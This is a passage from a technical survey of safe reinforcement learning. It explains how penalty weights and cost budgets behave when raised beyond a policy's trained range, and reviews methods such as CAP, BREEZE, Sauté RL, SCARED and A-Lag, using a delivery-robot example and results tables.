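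Methods for fixed data can't rely on that correction. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the cost network to give unsafe and out-of-distribution actions an average cost of at least a chosen threshold. In *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation*, Guan, Xue and colleagues (2024) describe a method by Xu and colleagues that treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe and updates the policy only on safe ones. *LexiSafe* (2026) learns values from recorded actions to avoid querying unfamiliar ones, and uses an asymmetric loss that discourages low cost estimates.

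Another approach, used in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), records where high costs occurred and adds a cost near those regions, so the agent is penalized before it enters them again. This helps with dangers the agent has already met, but it can't raise the cost estimate for a loading bay that was never wet during a recorded trip.

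### CAP: charging for uncertainty

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. The model predicts the next state, and errors in those predictions can make a dangerous plan look safe. Ma and colleagues prove that a policy's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus a constant times the model's error along the predicted path. Their method, CAP, therefore replaces the cost of each step with

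c(s, a) + κu(s, a),

where u measures the model's uncertainty and κ sets how heavily to charge for it. If u is at least as large as the model's error, with κ set to the constant from the proof, any plan that meets the budget in the model also meets it in reality.

For small environments, Ma and colleagues give a formula for u that makes this guarantee hold with high probability. The formula is very demanding. With 64 states, four actions and 95% confidence, an agent would have to try an action about 8,000 times in the same state before u fell to 0.1. In practice they use κ/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action there, and adjust κ after each round:

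κ_{t+1} = max{0, κ_t + α(J_c − C)}.

Here J_c is the measured cost, C is the limit and α is a step size. The rule looks like the one for a Lagrange multiplier, but its effect is different. Raising λ gives more weight to every estimated cost, including those that are too low, whereas raising κ increases the estimated cost of an action in proportion to the uncertainty about it. In the example, a higher λ leads the robot to B, and a high enough κ keeps it on A.

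Ma and colleagues first tested CAP in 100 random 8-by-8 grid worlds, with 30 rounds of 500 samples in each. CAP came close to the best possible policy and never exceeded the cost limit. With κ fixed at 0, the agent eventually reached the best policy too, but exceeded the limit more often than any other version. Fixing κ at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 led to lower returns and some violations, because a value that suited one world was too small or too large for another.

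The next experiments used a simulated running robot with a speed limit and a racing car that must never skid. The comparison methods, FOCOPS and a Lagrangian version of PPO, learned without a model and trained for longer.

| Task and method | Training episodes | Final return | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, limit 152: CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
| Running: PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 |
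| Running: FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160.2 | 203 |
| Racing, limit 0: CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Racing: PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| Racing: FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

CAP exceeded the speed limit in fewer than 2% of its running episodes, compared with 11% and 20% for the other two. After 100 episodes the others had no violations either, but they hadn't yet learned to run fast. On the racing task, almost half of CAP's episodes included a skid, so its uncertainty penalty fell well short of guaranteeing safety there. In both tasks, the agent often broke the limit when κ was fixed at 0 or 0.1, and often failed to learn to earn any reward when κ was fixed at 10.

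CAP measures the true cost after every round and adds the new experience to its model. Someone with only a fixed dataset can still penalize uncertainty, but has no measured cost for adjusting κ, so must choose it in advance.

### Conservative zero-shot learning

A zero-shot policy needs reliable estimates for a whole family of tasks. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) studied how forward-backward models perform when trained on little data. On a set of maze tasks, the models predicted higher returns as the datasets became smaller and less varied, but the policies earned little.

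They tried two corrections. Value-conservative training (VC-FB) lowers F·z for the actions that currently score highest and raises it for recorded actions. Measure-conservative training (MC-FB) does the same with the predicted visits F·B(s′), so the model treats unfamiliar actions as unlikely to lead to any particular state.

Jeen and colleagues tested the models on 17 tasks with two walking robots, a robot arm and a maze, using 100,000 recorded moves from each of three datasets per domain. Averaged over the middle half of the results, the ordinary model scored 99, while the corrected models, MC-FB and VC-FB, scored 136 and 148. On the full datasets the scores were 256, 271 and 267, so the corrections helped much less when data were plentiful. On a different benchmark with narrower data, the ordinary model reached only 10% of the score of a method trained separately for each task. VC-FB scored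 6.8 times as much as the ordinary model, but still less than the single-task method.

None of these tasks had a safety cost, which matters most for MC-FB. Jeen and colleagues derive it for rewards that are never negative, where predicting fewer visits can only lower an action's value. A penalty makes the reward negative in unsafe states. Suppose an unfamiliar action leads to one wet tile and λ is 10. If MC-FB halves the predicted visits, the expected penalty drops from 10 to 5, and the action looks safer than it is. VC-FB lowers the total score, including both reward and penalty, so it still counts against unfamiliar actions as long as training includes similar task vectors.

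*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* found that such corrections are insufficient. In both the ordinary model and MC-FB, many predicted visit counts were enormous or negative, although a policy can't visit a state a negative number of times. A penalty turns a negative prediction into a bonus. At λ = 10, a prediction of −0.5 visits to a wet tile adds 5 to an action's score.

The paper's own method, BREEZE, estimates the value of each state from recorded actions only. It also keeps the policy π close to the recorded behaviour μ:

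π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) · exp(α(F·z − V)),

where V is the value of the state and α controls how far π may depart from the data. In principle, an action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero at every λ. A rare action can still win. Suppose the recorded robot took A 99% of the time and B 1%, and α is 1. B becomes the more likely choice only when λ passes 28, compared with 5 without this restriction. If the operator rescales the task vector to a fixed length, the estimated advantage of B stops growing with λ, and B may never overtake A.

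BREEZE then draws several actions from this policy and takes the one with the highest F·z, which brings back part of the problem. At λ = 10, without rescaling, the policy would give B a probability of only 2.7%. But B would appear at least once in ten draws 24% of the time, and it would be chosen whenever it appeared.

The tests covered 12 tasks in three domains, with four datasets for each domain. The table shows some of the scores.

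| Domain and dataset | Ordinary model | VC-FB | MC-FB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, RND, full | 661 | 653 | 659 | 693 |
| Walker, RND, 100,000 moves | 264 | 350 | 287 | 525 |
| Quadruped, RND, full | 671 | 609 | 684 | 725 |
| Quadruped, RND, 100,000 moves | 176 | 233 | 123 | 474 |
| Quadruped, PROTO, 100,000 moves | 198 | 106 | 240 | 181 |

BREEZE had the highest score in 9 of the 12 combinations of domain and dataset with full data, and in 11 of the 12 with 100,000 moves. VC-FB scored below the ordinary model in 10 of the 12 with full data, a less favourable result than Jeen and colleagues found. These are the best scores reached during training, and an operator without test runs couldn't know when to stop training to get them.

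Staying close to the data accounts for only part of BREEZE's advantage, because BREEZE also uses larger, attention-based networks and a diffusion model to choose actions. Replacing the diffusion model with a simpler policy reduced the score on the quadruped's RND data from 725 to 530 but raised the score on the walker's from 693 to 707. The diffusion model also makes BREEZE slower to run. The tests, like those of Jeen and colleagues, measured only reward.

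### Whether caution keeps a policy in familiar states

Recorded behaviour often comes from people trying to avoid accidents, or from controllers designed to avoid them. In that case, a higher penalty should push the policy towards behaviour already in the data, and the errors described above would rarely matter.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies for a simulated drone on fixed data, each with a different fixed penalty weight λ. As λ rose across five settings, cost fell from 18.18 times the limit to zero. Cost fell similarly in a test with another limit. Larger penalties didn't make the drone less safe, presumably because the data covered safe flight well enough.

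The robot example shows why safe data help. If cost estimates can't go below zero, B's estimated cost can be lower than A's by at most A's own cost. If A's cost is 0.5 and its reward is 1 higher, the robot can't switch to B below λ = 2, however bad the estimate for B. If A's cost is 0.01, it can't switch below λ = 100, and if A has no cost, it never switches. These limits hold only if the reward estimates and A's cost estimate are accurate. The data must also include some accidents. If every recorded trip were dry, the network would have no basis for predicting a cost anywhere, and raising λ would have little effect or an arbitrary one.

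The argument fails when the familiar behaviour is unsafe. Suppose 990 of 1,000 recorded trips went through the puddle and 10 went round it. A higher λ then pushes the robot away from the only route well covered by its data, towards whichever alternative has the lowest estimated cost, which could be the dry detour or the loading bay. Guan and colleagues say that learning a safe policy from fixed data requires many recordings of safe behaviour. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats safety, reward and closeness to the data as three competing aims. When most recorded trips are unsafe, as here, safety conflicts with closeness to the data.

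Pessimism doesn't settle that conflict, because a rare safe route looks as uncertain as a rare dangerous one. Suppose the detour has an estimated cost of 0, plus a margin of 2.5 for uncertainty after ten recorded trips. The puddle's cost is 2, so the robot keeps driving through it. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, ten more recorded detours would reduce it to about 1.8, and the detour would look safer than the puddle. Raising λ can't change which route looks safer, because it multiplies both costs by the same number.

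## Finding the trained range and keeping the penalty inside it

Before raising λ from 5 to 20, the operator of a trained policy should find out which inputs the network was trained on, then test how the policy behaves as λ goes beyond that range. If the range is too narrow, the designer can retrain the policy on a wider one, or give it an input with natural limits, such as a budget. If retraining is impossible, the operator can keep the input at the edge of the range and accept less caution than they wanted.

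### Recording what the network received

A network learns only from the inputs that reach it during training, and these may not cover the range given in the run's settings, such as λ from 0 to 5. A useful log therefore records each input after any scaling. For a policy that takes λ, this means λ and the state. For a forward-backward model, it also means the length and direction of the task vector z, and for a sequence model, the return target, the remaining budget, and the rewards and costs in the history.

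Checking each input separately can miss large gaps in the training data, as in the earlier example of λ = 5 with a six-tile puddle. Suppose the robot met values of λ above 2 only with puddles of up to three tiles. Rescaling both inputs so that their training ranges, 0 to 5 and one to six tiles, run from 0 to 1 puts the new pair at (1, 1). The nearest training inputs are λ = 5 with three tiles, at (1, 0.4), and λ = 2 with six tiles, at (0.4, 1), both 0.6 away. If 99% of the inputs in a held-back part of the log lie within 0.1 of their nearest training input, the new pair is well outside the trained range.

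Budgets can have the same kind of gap. If every training episode starts with a budget of 15, the log will contain remaining budgets of 2, but only after the agent has used 13. If an operator then starts an episode with a budget of 2, the network was trained on that value, but never at the start of an episode.

With only two inputs, a grid makes the gaps visible. Kwon and colleagues divided the possible pairs of return target and remaining budget into 20 by 20 cells and counted how many cells their training data reached. A single step is enough to occupy a cell, so they also computed the entropy,

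−Σ p log p / log 400,

where p is the share of training steps in a cell. The entropy is 1 if the steps are spread evenly over all 400 cells and 0 if they all fall in one. In one dataset, the steps occupied 179 cells but had an entropy of only 0.549, the same as if they were spread evenly over about 27 cells. Many of the occupied cells therefore held very few examples.

A grid is impractical when there are many inputs, because ten inputs with 20 divisions each would need about ten trillion cells. Distances to the training examples still work, but when the task vector is long, every new task is far from every training example, so the operator should compare the penalised vector's distance with those of tasks the policy already does well.

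How much a dataset covers also depends on which quantities are measured. Kwon and colleagues made a second grid from the return and cost summed over long stretches of training. In three of five environments, the dataset that had covered more of the first grid covered slightly less of the second. The network never receives those sums, so the first grid is a better guide to whether it will have to extrapolate.

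### Raising λ on familiar tasks

The next step is to run the finished policy at several values of λ, some inside the trained range and some beyond it. The operator should use training tasks and the same starting conditions at each value, so that λ is the main thing that changes. If several networks trained from different random seeds are available, testing them all helps. The table shows an invented result for the robot. Its direct route has a return of 6 and a cost of 2, and its dry route has a return of 2 and no cost.

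| λ | Distance from training inputs | Return | Cost | Largest difference in cost between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

At λ = 20, the cost rises, the seeds disagree and the input is far from the training data, which together suggest that the network is extrapolating. Networks trained from different seeds tend to agree where the same data constrain them, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere. The result at λ = 10 is harder to interpret. The cost has stopped falling, which could mean that the network no longer responds to λ, but a cost of 0.1 already leaves little room for it to fall further.

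Each sign can have another cause:

| Pattern as λ rises | Another possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost stops falling | The policy has reached the lowest achievable cost | Train a new agent at the same λ |
| Cost rises | The policy relies on cost estimates that are too low | Compare estimated and measured costs |
| Seeds disagree | Accidents are rare and the test was short | Run more episodes with each seed |
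| Return collapses and cost is near zero | Staying put is the best choice at that λ | Calculate the penalised return of a cautious route |

If cost begins to rise at λ = 3, well inside the trained range, an unfamiliar λ is probably not the cause. Extrapolation is more likely if cost begins to rise just beyond 5, the top of the trained range, and an agent trained from scratch at the same λ behaves well.

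Kwon and colleagues ran a sweep like this on training tasks, with eight multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and three seeds, to set an upper limit for A-Lag, their method of adjusting the network's action probabilities. Larger multipliers lowered the return in all five environments. As the multiplier rose, the policy exceeded its budget less often in three environments, but sometimes more often in two navigation tasks. Extrapolation from an unfamiliar λ can't explain the increase, because A-Lag applies λ after the network has computed its output. The changed actions may have produced unfamiliar histories, or A-Lag's cost predictions, which cover only the next step, may have missed later collisions.

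Average cost alone is not enough to judge a setting. A policy that exceeds its budget by 1 in half of its episodes has the same average excess, 0.5, as one that exceeds it by 10 in one episode out of 20. The operator should record how often the policy exceeds the budget and by how much. Measuring the rate of rare accidents also requires many test episodes. After 20 episodes without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 accident-free episodes.

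A sweep on training tasks doesn't show how the policy behaves on a new floor, where the positions and the history may be unfamiliar as well. A second sweep on a few held-back tasks gives some idea of how well the result generalizes.

### Training on more budgets

If the range is too narrow, the most direct remedy is to include the missing settings in training. Kwon and colleagues tested this with budgets, using their teacher program to record two kinds of dataset. In the "fixed" kind, every history used the largest budget, 15 or 50 depending on the task. In the "dynamic" kind, each history used a budget drawn at random from a range, such as 1 to 15.

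They trained one set of policies on each dataset with the same settings, and tested both sets on unseen tasks with budgets from the whole range. DarkRoom is a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot can't sense goals or hazards until it reaches them. In HalfCheetah and Ant, a running robot has to keep to a speed limit it isn't told. The last two columns show how dynamic budgets changed the average cost of the policy alone and of the policy with A-Lag.

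| Environment | Occupied cells, fixed / dynamic | Entropy, fixed / dynamic | Cost, policy alone | Cost, with A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 179 / 400 | 0.549 / 0.935 | Lower | Lower |
| PointGoal | 40 / 40 | 0.346 / 0.551 | Higher | Higher |
| CarGoal | 40 / 40 | 0.371 / 0.560 | Higher | Lower |
| HalfCheetah | 315 / 400 | 0.707 / 0.894 | Lower | Lower |
| Ant | 279 / 400 | 0.696 / 0.906 | Higher | Lower |

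(The return in PointGoal and CarGoal is always 0 or 1, so the data can occupy at most 40 cells.)

Dynamic budgets raised the return for both the policy alone and the policy with A-Lag in every environment except Ant, where the return fell with A-Lag. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the return almost doubled. But only DarkRoom and HalfCheetah showed improvements in both return and cost for both methods. In DarkRoom, the final return rose by 0.167 for the policy alone and 0.123 with A-Lag, and the average cost of both fell by about 0.8 per episode. They also exceeded the budget less often, by 8.5 and 9.7 percentage points respectively.

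Better coverage therefore didn't reliably make the policies safer. Entropy rose slightly more in Ant than in HalfCheetah, yet the average cost of the policy alone increased in Ant. That increase is uncertain, because the cost changed by +1.29, −1.95 and +3.67 in the three seeds.

Kwon and colleagues also point out that the experiment mixes two effects. The fixed-budget policies had never started an episode with less than the largest budget, but the tests often required it. Dynamic budgets may have helped because the training data were more varied, or because they included the budgets used in the tests. Testing whether variety itself helps would require another experiment. The comparison is still directly relevant to an operator who plans to lower the budget after training, because a policy trained on one budget would face the same mismatch.

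For a policy that takes λ, the equivalent is to draw training values from a range that extends past the largest value anyone expects to use. If λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 30, only 7% of the training values are below 2, where the robot should drive through the puddle. A designer can draw small values more often while still including enough large ones. With a fixed dataset, however, drawing more values of λ only trains the policy on more of λ's range and doesn't add the cautious actions that the dataset lacks.

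### Choosing task vectors and constraints from data

The designer widens the trained range of a behaviour foundation model by changing how task vectors are sampled during training. In the behavioural sampling mentioned earlier, Bendib and colleagues cut stretches of random length from the recorded trajectories, add up the discounted state features along each stretch and rescale the sum to a vector of length 1. Of all task vectors of length 1, this one gives the stretch the highest return. They then fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw the training tasks from it.

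Training on behavioural vectors did better than uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. With long task vectors of 750 or 1,000 entries, policies trained on uniformly sampled vectors almost completely failed for two of the three simulated robots, while policies trained on behavioural vectors kept much higher scores.

None of these tests included a safety penalty. Bendib and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can under-represent behaviour that is possible but rare in the data, and avoidance may be one such behaviour. In the earlier dataset, 990 trips go through the puddle and 10 go round it, so about 99% of whole-trip vectors describe driving through water. The improved sampling could then make ordinary driving more reliable but give the policy little practice at the task defined by a large penalty.

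A designer who knows the cost function in advance could include penalised vectors in training. They would compute z_R − λz_C for a range of λ values, rescale each result to the training length and use these vectors for some of the training tasks. Bendib and colleagues train the state features first and then fix them, which would make this easier because the penalised vectors wouldn't change while the policy learns. But the best share of penalised vectors is unknown. When Bendib and colleagues mixed uniformly drawn vectors into their own, performance usually fell, so adding tasks can reduce useful training on others. Penalised vectors may be more informative than uniform ones, but this needs testing.

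*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to safety constraints. An operator shows a robot an image of a situation to avoid, such as objects in a particular part of a table. A learned model predicts what will happen next, and a safety policy takes over if the robot is about to get too close to the forbidden situation. In training, any image from the model's dataset can serve as the forbidden one, so the policy is trained on many different constraints.

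In one test, the robot arm had to keep objects out of a region that lay between two others. Three separate filters, each trained for one fixed region, did not classify the new region as unsafe, but the conditioned filter did. In a simulated driving task, the conditioned filter performed about as well as one trained for a single constraint. These results are evidence that a network can interpolate between constraints when training covers them well, but not that it can extrapolate beyond them. Agrawal and colleagues say their system adapts only to images seen in training.

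### Giving the policy a budget instead of a penalty

A penalty weight has no upper limit, so any finite training range leaves larger values untrained. A budget for a cost that is never negative can't usefully go below zero, so the designer can keep the penalty inside the training algorithm and give the policy a remaining budget instead.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this by adding the remaining budget to the state. If d is the budget and c the cost of a step, the added number z starts at 1 and changes by

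z′ = z − c/d.

There is also a version that discounts later costs. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty of n on every step instead. Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to cross four wet tiles. Each tile lowers z by 0.25, so the penalties begin with the fifth, when z reaches −0.25.

This limits the cost of every episode, not only the average. Sootla and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the optimal values approach those of a problem in which the agent must never exceed the budget. The policy takes z as input, so it can drive normally when it has plenty of budget left and take the dry route when it has almost none. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the input in one task, the agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused.

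They added this change to three standard algorithms and tested them on a task in which the agent swings up a pendulum while avoiding a range of unsafe angles. All three stayed within the budget in every test run, while versions with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it in some. In a harder robot navigation task, the modified agent still exceeded the budget in a few runs.

The penalty n can still be too large for training. In a double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high cost, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs in that task lie between 0 and 1. The differences were small. The designer can find a suitable n before anyone uses the policy, and after training the operator changes only the budget.

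With the flat penalty, once the robot has exceeded its budget, every step has a penalty of n, whether the next tile is wet or dry. If reaching the charging point ends the episode, the quickest way to stop the penalties is to drive straight there, through any puddle on the way. The training objective therefore gives no reason for caution after the budget has run out, and the operator needs a separate rule for that case, such as stopping the robot.

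Sootla and colleagues also took policies trained with a budget of 60 and tested them with starting budgets of 40 and 80. If 60 corresponds to z = 1, the new starting values of z are 0.67 and 1.33. The value 1.33 is higher than any in training, and 0.67 occurred in training only after the agent had spent some of its budget. The policies did about as well as those trained for 40 and 80, but a few runs exceeded the budget. Policies trained with random starting budgets between 5 and 100 were better at staying within it.

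### SCARED

Moeini and colleagues also give their in-context agent a budget. Their method, SCARED, trains the policy over sequences of K episodes. Let C_k be the expected cost of episode k and d the budget. The policy maximises its total expected return minus

λ · Σ max{0, C_k − d},

and the training algorithm then updates the multiplier:

λ′ = max{0, λ + η · max_k(C_k − d)},

where η is the step size. Suppose the budget is 10, three episodes cost 16, 12 and 7, and λ is 2. The penalty is 2 × (6 + 2 + 0) = 16. The third episode adds nothing, and its unused budget doesn't offset the overspending in the others. With η = 0.1, the worst episode raises λ to 2.6. If the costs later fall to 9, 8 and 6, the worst episode is 1 below the budget and λ drops to 2.5.

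Moeini and colleagues use a single multiplier because having one for each episode would require fixing the number of episodes in advance, and it made training less stable. They prove that if the updates no longer change the policy or λ, the policy is the best one that keeps every episode's expected cost within the budget. Conversely, every such best policy remains a solution for any λ above a certain size, as with the exact penalties described earlier. The proof assumes that the constrained problem has suitable solutions, and it doesn't show that training will always reach one.

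The multiplier λ is used only during training. The finished policy receives its history and the remaining budget, which resets to d at the start of each episode. Even if λ reached 1,000 in training, the policy would still receive a starting budget such as 10, which an operator who wants more caution can lower to 5.

In the grid world, training used budgets from 1 to 15 and the tests used budgets from 1 to 10. In the navigation tasks, both used 10 to 50. The tests with running robots used 0 to 5. Each test averaged the results over 100 budgets. As the history grew, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell in every environment. When Moeini and colleagues raised the budget, total return rose, and in nearly all cases the cost of the worst episode stayed close to the budget without exceeding it. The comparison methods didn't respond consistently to the budget. In the grid world, for instance, the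 distilled policy's return fell as the budget rose.

The grid and navigation tests placed goals and obstacles near the edge of the map, whereas training had placed them near the centre. The tests therefore show that the policy can use budgets from the training range in new layouts, but not how it would handle a budget outside that range. In the grid world, even a starting budget of zero would be outside the range, although the policy may have had a remaining budget of zero later in a training episode.

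Using a budget also means deciding how much cost is acceptable, rather than setting a penalty weight such as λ = 20. A policy with a generous budget may use all of it, even where a little more caution would lose almost no reward. Costs measured in an earlier sweep can help with the choice. If the old policy was cautious enough at a cost of 0.4 per episode, 0.4 is a sensible first budget.

### Stopping at the edge of the range

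If nobody can retrain the policy, the operator can cap λ at the highest trained value. Suppose the robot's training range ends at λ = 5 and the floor is now only damp. The direct route has a return of 6 and crosses two tiles with a cost of 0.125 each, for a total cost of 0.25. The dry route still has a return of 2 and no cost. It becomes the better choice only when λ is above (6 − 2)/0.25 = 16, so the operator asks for λ = 20.

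| | Direct route | Dry route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised return at λ = 20 | 1 | 2 | Dry route |
| Penalised return at λ = 5 | 4.75 | 2 | Direct route |

The capped policy receives λ = 5 and takes the direct route. This is correct for λ = 5, but the operator asked for λ = 20. If the budget is 0.1, each trip exceeds it by 0.15. The operator can't see this if the program silently replaces 20 with 5, so the program should report the requested value, the applied value, the measured cost and the budget. The operator can then decide whether to accept the difference, find another safeguard or have the policy retrained on a wider range.

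When λ adjusts automatically, the cap must apply to the stored value as well as to the network's input. Otherwise the stored λ can rise to 50 while the policy receives 5. If the cost later falls below the budget, the policy will keep receiving 5 until the stored value falls back to 5, which took 450 rounds in the earlier example.

Task vectors need more care, because clipping each entry separately can change the task. With z_R = (1, 0) and z_C = (0.6, 0.8), the penalised vector at λ = 10 is (−5, −8). If a program limits each entry to between −2 and 2, the result is (−2, −2), which equals

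−0.5 z_R − 2.5 z_C.

This vector penalizes the task's reward as well as cost. Rescaling the whole vector, as before, prevents this. If the vector's direction is outside the trained range, the operator can lower λ until the vector is back inside it.

Another option is to replace an unfamiliar input with the nearest one from training. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a simulated driving task. They trained one version of their system on only nine representative constraints and, at run time, replaced each new constraint with the nearest of the nine. This version distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 94.2% for a version trained on constraints from the whole dataset. Starting from states where safety was possible, it avoided the forbidden region in 90.4% of runs, compared with 92.4% for the other version. Some of this loss may come from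 training on so few constraints. But with any replacement, the policy may respond correctly to the input it receives and still avoid the wrong region.

### Searching among task vectors

With a behaviour foundation model, the operator can also search for a task vector that works, as *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* recommends. This is a form of fast adaptation, because the network stays fixed. The operator tries several vectors of the trained length, measures the return and cost of each, and keeps the one with the highest return among those whose cost is within the budget.

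Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the tests give these invented results for vectors in the two-dimensional example:

| Angle of vector | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| −60° | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| −80° | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| −100° | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| −124° | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The formula's vector for λ = 20 points at about −124°, but the one at −100° has the same cost and a higher return. If the network were exact, the formula would give the best policy for λ = 20. With an imperfect network, a search based on measured results can find a better vector. The search can also stay close to the training vectors, because it doesn't have to use the vector the formula gives.

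The search has to measure real costs, so the operator should run it in a simulator or somewhere accidents do little harm. If the search tries many vectors with only a few episodes each, the chosen vector may look best by chance, because the lowest of several noisy cost estimates tends to be too low. New test episodes with that vector give a fairer estimate. When z has 50 entries, testing every direction is impossible. The operator can search only the arc between z_R and −z_C, which leaves one angle to choose, but the best vector may lie outside that arc.

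A search can't find behaviour that the network never learned, so it won't produce a dry route if no trained vector takes the robot round the puddle. Some budgets also require a mixture of routes, as the budget of 0.5 did for the original puddle, and a policy that always chooses the same action in each state can't provide one. To get a mixture, the operator can switch between two vectors from trip to trip, or the designer can train a soft forward-backward model, whose policies keep some randomness in their actions, so that a single vector can produce several routes.

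## Applying the penalty outside the policy network

An operator who can't retrain the policy can also leave its input alone and correct the actions it proposes. The network outputs its usual probabilities, and a separate step then makes unsafe actions less likely. Because λ enters only that step, raising it doesn't directly give the network an unfamiliar input. But the correction depends on accurate predictions of how unsafe each action will be.

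### A-Lag: reweighting actions by predicted cost

A-Lag, short for "action-level Lagrangian", adds such a step to a policy distilled from recorded histories. Kwon and colleagues give the network a second output, the cost head, which predicts the immediate cost of each action. It is trained on the recorded steps to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual cost, with both divided by the standard deviation of the cost in the training data. This training adjusts only the head, so it doesn't affect how the policy learns.

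If π(a) is the policy's probability for action a and ĉ(a) is the predicted cost, the agent acts with probabilities

π_λ(a) = π(a) · exp(−λĉ(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the policy chooses a costly action with probability 0.7 and a free one with probability 0.3, and the predicted costs are 1 and 0. At λ = 1, the costly action's weight is 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26, so its probability falls to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.3) = 0.46. At λ = 5 it falls to 0.02.

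Kwon and colleagues show that, of all distributions over actions, π_λ minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy plus λ times the expected predicted cost. The original policy therefore constrains π_λ less as λ grows. Suppose the policy chooses one action with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.001, and the head predicts costs of 0.1 and 0. At λ = 10 the rare action's probability is only 0.3%, but at λ = 100 it is 96%. If the head has the two costs the wrong way round, the agent at λ = 100 takes the worse action almost every time. Methods that maximise Q_r − λQ_c magnify cost errors in the same way, although here the policy's own probabilities delay the effect.

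### Why the predicted cost cannot rise

For a fixed history, raising λ never increases the expected predicted cost. Let m be the expected predicted cost at the current λ. Raising λ by a small amount h multiplies each action's probability by about 1 − h(ĉ(a) − m), so actions that cost more than average become less likely and the others more likely. The expected predicted cost then changes by

−h · Σ π_λ(a) · ĉ(a) · (ĉ(a) − m) = −h · Var(ĉ),

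where Var(ĉ) is the variance of the predicted cost under π_λ. A variance is never negative, so the expected predicted cost either falls or stays the same.

With two actions that have costs 1 and 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the action with cost 1. The variance is 0.21 at λ = 0, 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.015 at λ = 5. Raising λ further has almost no effect, because the agent already takes the zero-cost action nearly every time. If the head predicts the same cost for every action, the variance is zero and λ has no effect.

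### Updating the multiplier between episodes

A-Lag starts each run on a new task with λ = 0 and adjusts it after every episode:

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η · (G_k − B)/B_max, kept between 0 and λ_max.

Here G_k is the measured cost of episode k, B is the budget and B_max is the largest budget used in that environment. The step size η equals λ_max. In DarkRoom, the grid world with a hidden goal, λ_max is 1 and B_max is 15. If the budget is 5 and the first episode has a cost of 11, λ rises to 6/15 = 0.4. If the second episode has a cost of 2, λ falls to 0.2.

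This is the usual Lagrange multiplier update, which can drive λ beyond the trained range when the policy takes λ as input. Here the policy never receives λ, and an upper limit, λ_max, stops λ from growing indefinitely. Kwon and colleagues set λ_max with a fixed rule. They take the largest multiplier in the earlier training-task sweep, which ran from 0.3 to 1,000, up to which the final return stays above 75% of the return at λ = 0. If the returns at 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 were 98%, 90%, 80% and 60% of the return at λ = 0, λ_max would be 3.

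The rule set the limit on λ at 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. The rule limits how much return the agent can lose on the training tasks, but it doesn't check safety. In CarGoal, the share of episodes over budget sometimes rose as λ increased, even when λ was below the limit.

### What the correction leaves exposed

The proof holds the history fixed, but the corrected actions change the history, as in the earlier example of a robot that keeps away from walls. If the new history is unlike those in training, the policy may propose worse actions, and the cost head, which uses the same internal representation, may predict their costs badly.

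The head also learns only from actions that the teacher program took. In DarkRoom, the teacher's search never repeats a move that incurred a cost, so examples of such repeats must come mainly from the weaker of the two recorded experts, which acts at random 30% of the time. Yet the head has to predict this cost when the policy is about to repeat such a move.

Because the head predicts only the next step's cost, it can also miss dangers further ahead. Suppose a narrow passage leads to a puddle that the robot can't avoid once it is inside. The step into the passage has no cost, so A-Lag doesn't penalize it at any λ. By the time the head predicts a cost, every remaining action may lead into the water.

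With continuous actions, such as motor commands, a large λ can push the action itself far outside the data. The policy then outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v for each command, and the head predicts a cost of b + ga + κa²/2, where κ is never negative. Reweighting gives another normal distribution, with mean

(μ/v − λg)/(1/v + λκ).

If the predicted cost is a straight line, κ is 0 and the mean moves by −λgv. With g = 1, v = 0.1 and λ = 100, it moves by −10. If the policy's mean was 0.2, the new mean is −9.8. If valid commands lie between −1 and 1, the program clips this to −1, which is full reverse. The proof applies to the command before clipping.

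Curvature limits this movement. With κ = 1, the new mean is −0.89, and it never goes below −1 however large λ becomes. A small variance also limits it, so A-Lag changes a command less when the policy predicts it with more certainty. But Kwon and colleagues start training with κ = 0.001, which would let the mean move almost as far as it would with no curvature, so the limit depends on how much curvature the head learns from the data.

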